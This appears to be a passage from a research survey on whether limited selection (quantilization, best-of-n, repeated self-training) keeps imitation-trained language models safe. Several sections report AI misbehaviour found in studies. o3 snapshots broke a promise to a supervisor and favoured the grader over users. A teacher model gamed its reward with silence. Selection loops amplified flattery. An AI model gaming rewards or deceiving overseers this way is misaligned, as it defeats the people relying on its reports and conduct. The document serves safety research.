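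Automatic checks reward a model less than graders do for merely looking correct, because a wrong number fails however well the model presents it. But the subjects with automatic checks are also the ones least like policy or philosophy, so the habits a model learns from them must generalize further to apply there.

There is some evidence that good habits partly transfer to other tasks. After a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, R1's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%, while its score on a test of judges' preferences fell from 77.0 to 73.2. But much of the gain on facts only made up for a loss in the previous stage, and factual questions are themselves checkable. Bad habits also partly transfer, as Liang and colleagues found with shopping assistants. METR's finding on philosophical arguments suggests that success in mathematics hasn't yet brought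 equally good judgment in philosophy.

Developers could test for the two habits by asking questions that look impossible to check but whose answers they know, such as the results of unpublished experiments. If a model is less accurate on these than on equally hard questions that look checkable, it has probably learned to satisfy its graders. The test would work for much of science and some of policy, but not for ethics, where nobody has known answers to compare the model's with.

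## Whether limited selection keeps such a model safe

When nobody can check the answers, a developer can still limit how strictly the filter selects. Copying the best-liked tenth of human comments should change a model less than copying the best-liked thousandth. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this intuition into a mathematical guarantee, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her result is the strongest formal argument that filtered imitation could be safe.

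### A limit on expected harm

The guarantee applies to a quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a version that ranks human demonstrations and imitates only the top fraction. If the score is votes, this is the same as training on the top-voted comments.

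Let D(x) be the probability that a random comment from the whole forum is x, Q(x) the same probability after filtering, and h(x) the harm x does, which is never below zero. Filtering shares out the probability of the discarded comments among those that remain. Each remaining comment becomes 1/q times as likely, and none becomes more likely than that:

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q

Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all comments gives

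Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(x)h(x)

The left side is the expected harm after filtering, and the sum on the right is the expected harm before filtering. Keeping the top 1% can therefore multiply expected harm by at most 100, however badly votes measure quality. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

Suppose a forum has a million comments, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are seriously manipulative. A top-1% filter keeps 10,000 comments. If votes are unrelated to manipulation, about one manipulative comment passes and the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. If every manipulative comment wins enough votes to pass, the rate rises to 1 in 100, the most the guarantee allows. Pessimists describe this worst case, in which manipulation is very good at winning approval.

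The table gives the limits for other filters. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, as in the score model.

| Share of comments kept | Largest possible increase in harm | Highest possible rate of manipulative comments | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 in 5,000 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 in 100 | 2.67 |
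| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 1 in 10 | 3.37 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | All of them | 3.96 |

Each further row adds less to the score than the one before, but once the filter keeps 10% or less, each further row also multiplies the possible harm by ten, so mild filters are the better choice.

The guarantee is useful only against rare faults. In Fischer and colleagues' sample of security code from Stack Overflow, 45% of the answers were insecure, so if a filter kept half of them, 90% of those it kept could be insecure. Flattery and overconfidence are probably also too common for the guarantee to help much.

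It also requires knowing how much harm ordinary comments do, not just that they do more good than harm. Suppose one comment in 10,000 talks a reader into a scam and one in 10,000 talks a reader out of one, so the forum does no net harm. A filter could keep the harmful comments and drop the helpful ones. Carey proves that if the effects a score doesn't measure can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only unfiltered imitation has any guarantee.

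Finally, the guarantee covers only the selected comments. A model trained on those comments only approximates them, so it will sometimes write things that none of them contain. Sampling at a low temperature removes the guarantee altogether, because it can make one answer almost certain, no matter how rare it was on the forum.

Carey tested filtered imitation on three computer tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward rather than moving forward. In all three tasks, imitating the top-scoring demonstrations worked better than reinforcement learning on the flawed score. But it did substantially better than imitating every demonstration only at hopping, and only when Carey kept the top 1%. It did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task that met the guarantee's conditions. The guarantee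 limits how much damage a bad score can do, but doesn't ensure that filtering will help.

### Distance from human writing

Researchers often express selection strength as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/D(x))

Cohen and colleagues explain the divergence as the average evidence a text gives about which source it came from. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Every comment that passes a top-1% filter is 100 times as likely to appear in the filtered collection as on the whole forum, so the divergence is log(1/q) = log 100, or 4.6 nats.

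Another common method is to generate n drafts and keep the best. Many researchers gave its divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for 100 drafts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact if the model is unlikely to write the same draft twice. But a model that can only answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability, never diverges by more than 0.7 nats, however many drafts it produces.

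Keeping the best of 100 drafts gives a lower divergence than a top-1% filter because the best of 100 falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. But it can still make harmful output up to 100 times as likely, the same maximum as the filter, because a harmful draft has 100 chances to appear and might be selected whenever it does.

A model might write exactly as people do, except that it manipulates the reader in 1 conversation out of 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. It would manipulate people 100 times as often, but its divergence from them would be only 0.04 nats, less than a hundredth of the top-1% filter's, because 99% of its conversations would look normal. Beirami and colleagues value a small divergence as a sign that a model has kept its abilities, which doesn't show that it is safe.

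Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme result, that the average of a heavy-tailed quantity can rise by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. Their theorem is about errors in a reward, but it applies equally to harm. An event that does a million units of harm adds one unit to the average if it happens once in a million times, and under a heavy tail such events are already common enough that raising their probability to that level barely affects the divergence. Taylor's guarantee still holds, provided that average harm was finite to begin with, because it limits the probability of each comment and not just an average over all of them.

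### Selecting more than once

After training a model on the top comments, a developer could have it write new ones, ask people to vote on those, and train it again on the winners. If each round keeps the top 1%, the limit on harm after two rounds is 10,000 times the original level. On the example forum, the first round could raise the share of manipulative comments to 1 in 100, and the second could then select only manipulative ones, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

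Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if the rounds continue. They assume that people choose among a model's outputs with probabilities proportional to eʳ, where r is the reward, or how much people like the output. They also assume that each new model reproduces the chosen outputs perfectly. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, the probability of output x after t rounds is proportional to

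p₀(x) × e^(t·r(x))

where p₀(x) is its probability at the start. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of β for each nat of divergence from the starting model leads to probabilities proportional to

p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Running t rounds of selection and imitation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty of β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.1, and every further round weakens the penalty.

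Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is flattering, and a flattering reply earns one more unit of reward than any other. Each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 2.7. Flattery makes up 1.5% of replies after five rounds, 69% after ten and 99.7% after fifteen, even though the developer has only trained the model to imitate.

When a model is repeatedly retrained on its own selected outputs, only the outputs with the highest reward survive in the end. Ferbach and colleagues show that adding some of the original data to every round keeps the model's divergence from that data bounded, while the average reward still ends up higher than it began. In their experiments on images and simple artificial data, the loop amplified the reward's biases. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) extends the theory to selection by a distorted signal. The model's fit to users'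 true preferences still improves in each round where the signal correlates positively with those preferences, but can otherwise drift away from its best value.

A developer who plans one round of selection may unknowingly carry out a second. Ferbach and colleagues point out that image generators often show users four pictures to choose from, and that public datasets include the pictures users chose. The same problem can arise with forums, since undisclosed AI comments have been posted on r/ChangeMyView. If some of the top-voted comments came from a model already trained on approval, filtering for them adds another round of selection.

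A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests running extra rounds on purpose, feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that the "fairly good biologist" it imitates gradually improves. The commenter isn't sure this would be safer than asking directly for superhuman work. The original poster replies that it seems at least somewhat better, but finds it entirely plausible that small steps could lead all the way from an average human to a very dangerous model.

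### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model responds to. A model will score well on almost any task if it works out what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

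The researchers fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
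|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended much more on what the documents had taught it about the grader. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used documents about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader instead of users or leadership grew during training, though the growth was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. When the documents set users' preferences against leadership's, the results changed comparatively little. All the snapshots came from one training run.

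A model trained once on upvoted comments has no grader during training, so it isn't rewarded for working out what a grader wants. It could still copy the habit from its examples. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues built a model that they knew would favor the grader. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to act on the grader's behalf, kept only the attempts whose final action did so, removed the instruction from the text and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model trained by this filtered imitation strongly favored the grader over users, although the original had already leaned that way. Forum regulars who write for votes may set a milder example, but they seldom say in their posts that they are doing so.

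### An optimizer held close to an imitator

Cohen and colleagues argue that the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty for diverging from a model that imitates people, won't reliably restrain a very capable system. The imitator's predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to things people would never do. Reinforcement learning can find those behaviors and make them common. This is particularly easy when the behaviors are simple, because a careful predictor tends not to rule out simple patterns. Switching to a simple behavior uses up some of the permitted divergence, but continuing it uses hardly any more.

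To test part of this argument, they had Mixtral, an open language model, play a teacher talking to a student played by an unmodified copy of Mixtral. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when the student's replies had a positive tone. A strict limit kept the teacher within 10 or 20 nats of the original Mixtral over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say almost nothing. The student then said nothing either, and since an empty reply counted as neutral, the teacher reliably received half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher moved partway towards the same behavior. GPT-3.5 judged the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

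A difference of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens in one of every 22,026 conversations happen in all of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The trained teacher was therefore probably more than 10 nats from real people, even though it was within 10 nats of a model that imitates them.

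Lengthening the conversation without raising the limit reduced the divergence per token, but silence remained about as common with a limit of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should measure total divergence. Divergence also adds up when replies are selected at every turn. Choosing the best of 12 replies, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion trials, allows up to 1.6 nats each time, or 16 over ten turns.

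The theory behind this concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can build, and the experiment produced nothing worse than a rude teacher. Still, the work identifies a real advantage of filtering human text. A person wrote every comment that passes the filter, so log(1/q) measures the distance from people. When a developer filters a model's own drafts, that distance is instead from an imitation of people, and the selected drafts can include things that no person would write.

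Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible theories of how people behave. The leftover probability is the chance that it requests a person's help. A model that stays close to this imitator would, with high probability, be at least as close to the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

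### Small biases in many conversations

Even a single mild filter could do a lot of harm without producing any extreme output. Suppose that when people are asked about a minor symptom, they advise waiting half the time and seeing a doctor half the time. Reassuring answers win slightly more votes, so a model trained on the top comments advises waiting 55% of the time. It diverges from people by only 0.005 nats on this choice. But over ten million conversations, 500,000 more people hear that they can wait, and some of them are seriously ill. Ten million human advisers would also be biased, but many of their biases would cancel out.

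Taylor's guarantee covers harms that add up across comments. With a top-1% filter, the total harm is at most 100 times what the same number of ordinary human comments would have caused, though that could still be large for a system that talks to millions of people.

The limit is much weaker for harms that depend on a combination of conversations. Suppose a reader loses their savings only if two answers in a row recommend the same scam, and 1 human answer in 10,000 recommends it. Two independent human answers would both recommend it once in 100 million times. After a top-1% filter, the rate could be as high as once in 10,000. That is a 10,000-fold increase, compared with at most 100-fold for a single answer. With three answers, the possible increase is a million-fold. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

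A steady bias is at least easier to detect than a rare manipulative comment. Among 10,000 sample answers, a shift from 50% to 55% would be obvious, while manipulation at a rate of 1 in 10,000 might not appear. But the developer has to think of measuring that particular bias, which OpenAI failed to do with flattery in GPT-4o.

### The cost of stopping early

Defenders of limited selection can accept most of these objections and still argue that the alternatives are worse. According to one reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, limited selection should be compared with systems that don't imitate people, not with plain imitation. A single round of filtering human text does well in that comparison because it has a known limit on rare harms, draws all its examples from people, and doesn't search for outputs that exploit the score.

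The mathematics of training supports this defense up to a point. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that imitating successful examples raises a lower limit on the model's chance of success, the quantity reinforcement learning is designed to maximize. At first, the two methods push the model in the same direction. As training continues, reinforcement learning gives more weight to successes the model has already made more likely, while imitation keeps weighting its examples equally and stops changing the model once it matches them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that training a model to avoid bad examples can make it fail catastrophically and that removing those examples makes training stable, but neither paper's result shows that the imitated examples are good.

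Limiting selection also limits capability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more powerful than the model it samples from only to the extent that it is more dangerous, and that the gain is small for the computing it takes. Picking from the top 1% requires generating about 100 drafts for every one the developer uses. Filtering forum posts avoids that computation because people have already written the drafts, but it discards 99% of the text.

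Supporters of imitation also expect it to fall behind other methods. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post, proposes imitating one particular person very closely and predicts that the copy could become a "modest safe superintelligence" by running faster than a human brain. But the post doesn't expect ordinary imitation by large neural networks to be safe by default, and it expects even a successful copy to improve more slowly with added computing power than models trained by reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues similarly describe their cautious imitator as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not to the best performance possible. A developer who stopped after one mild round of selection would therefore probably fall behind competitors who continued, which is why the forum post's plan works best if the world can pause the more dangerous methods.
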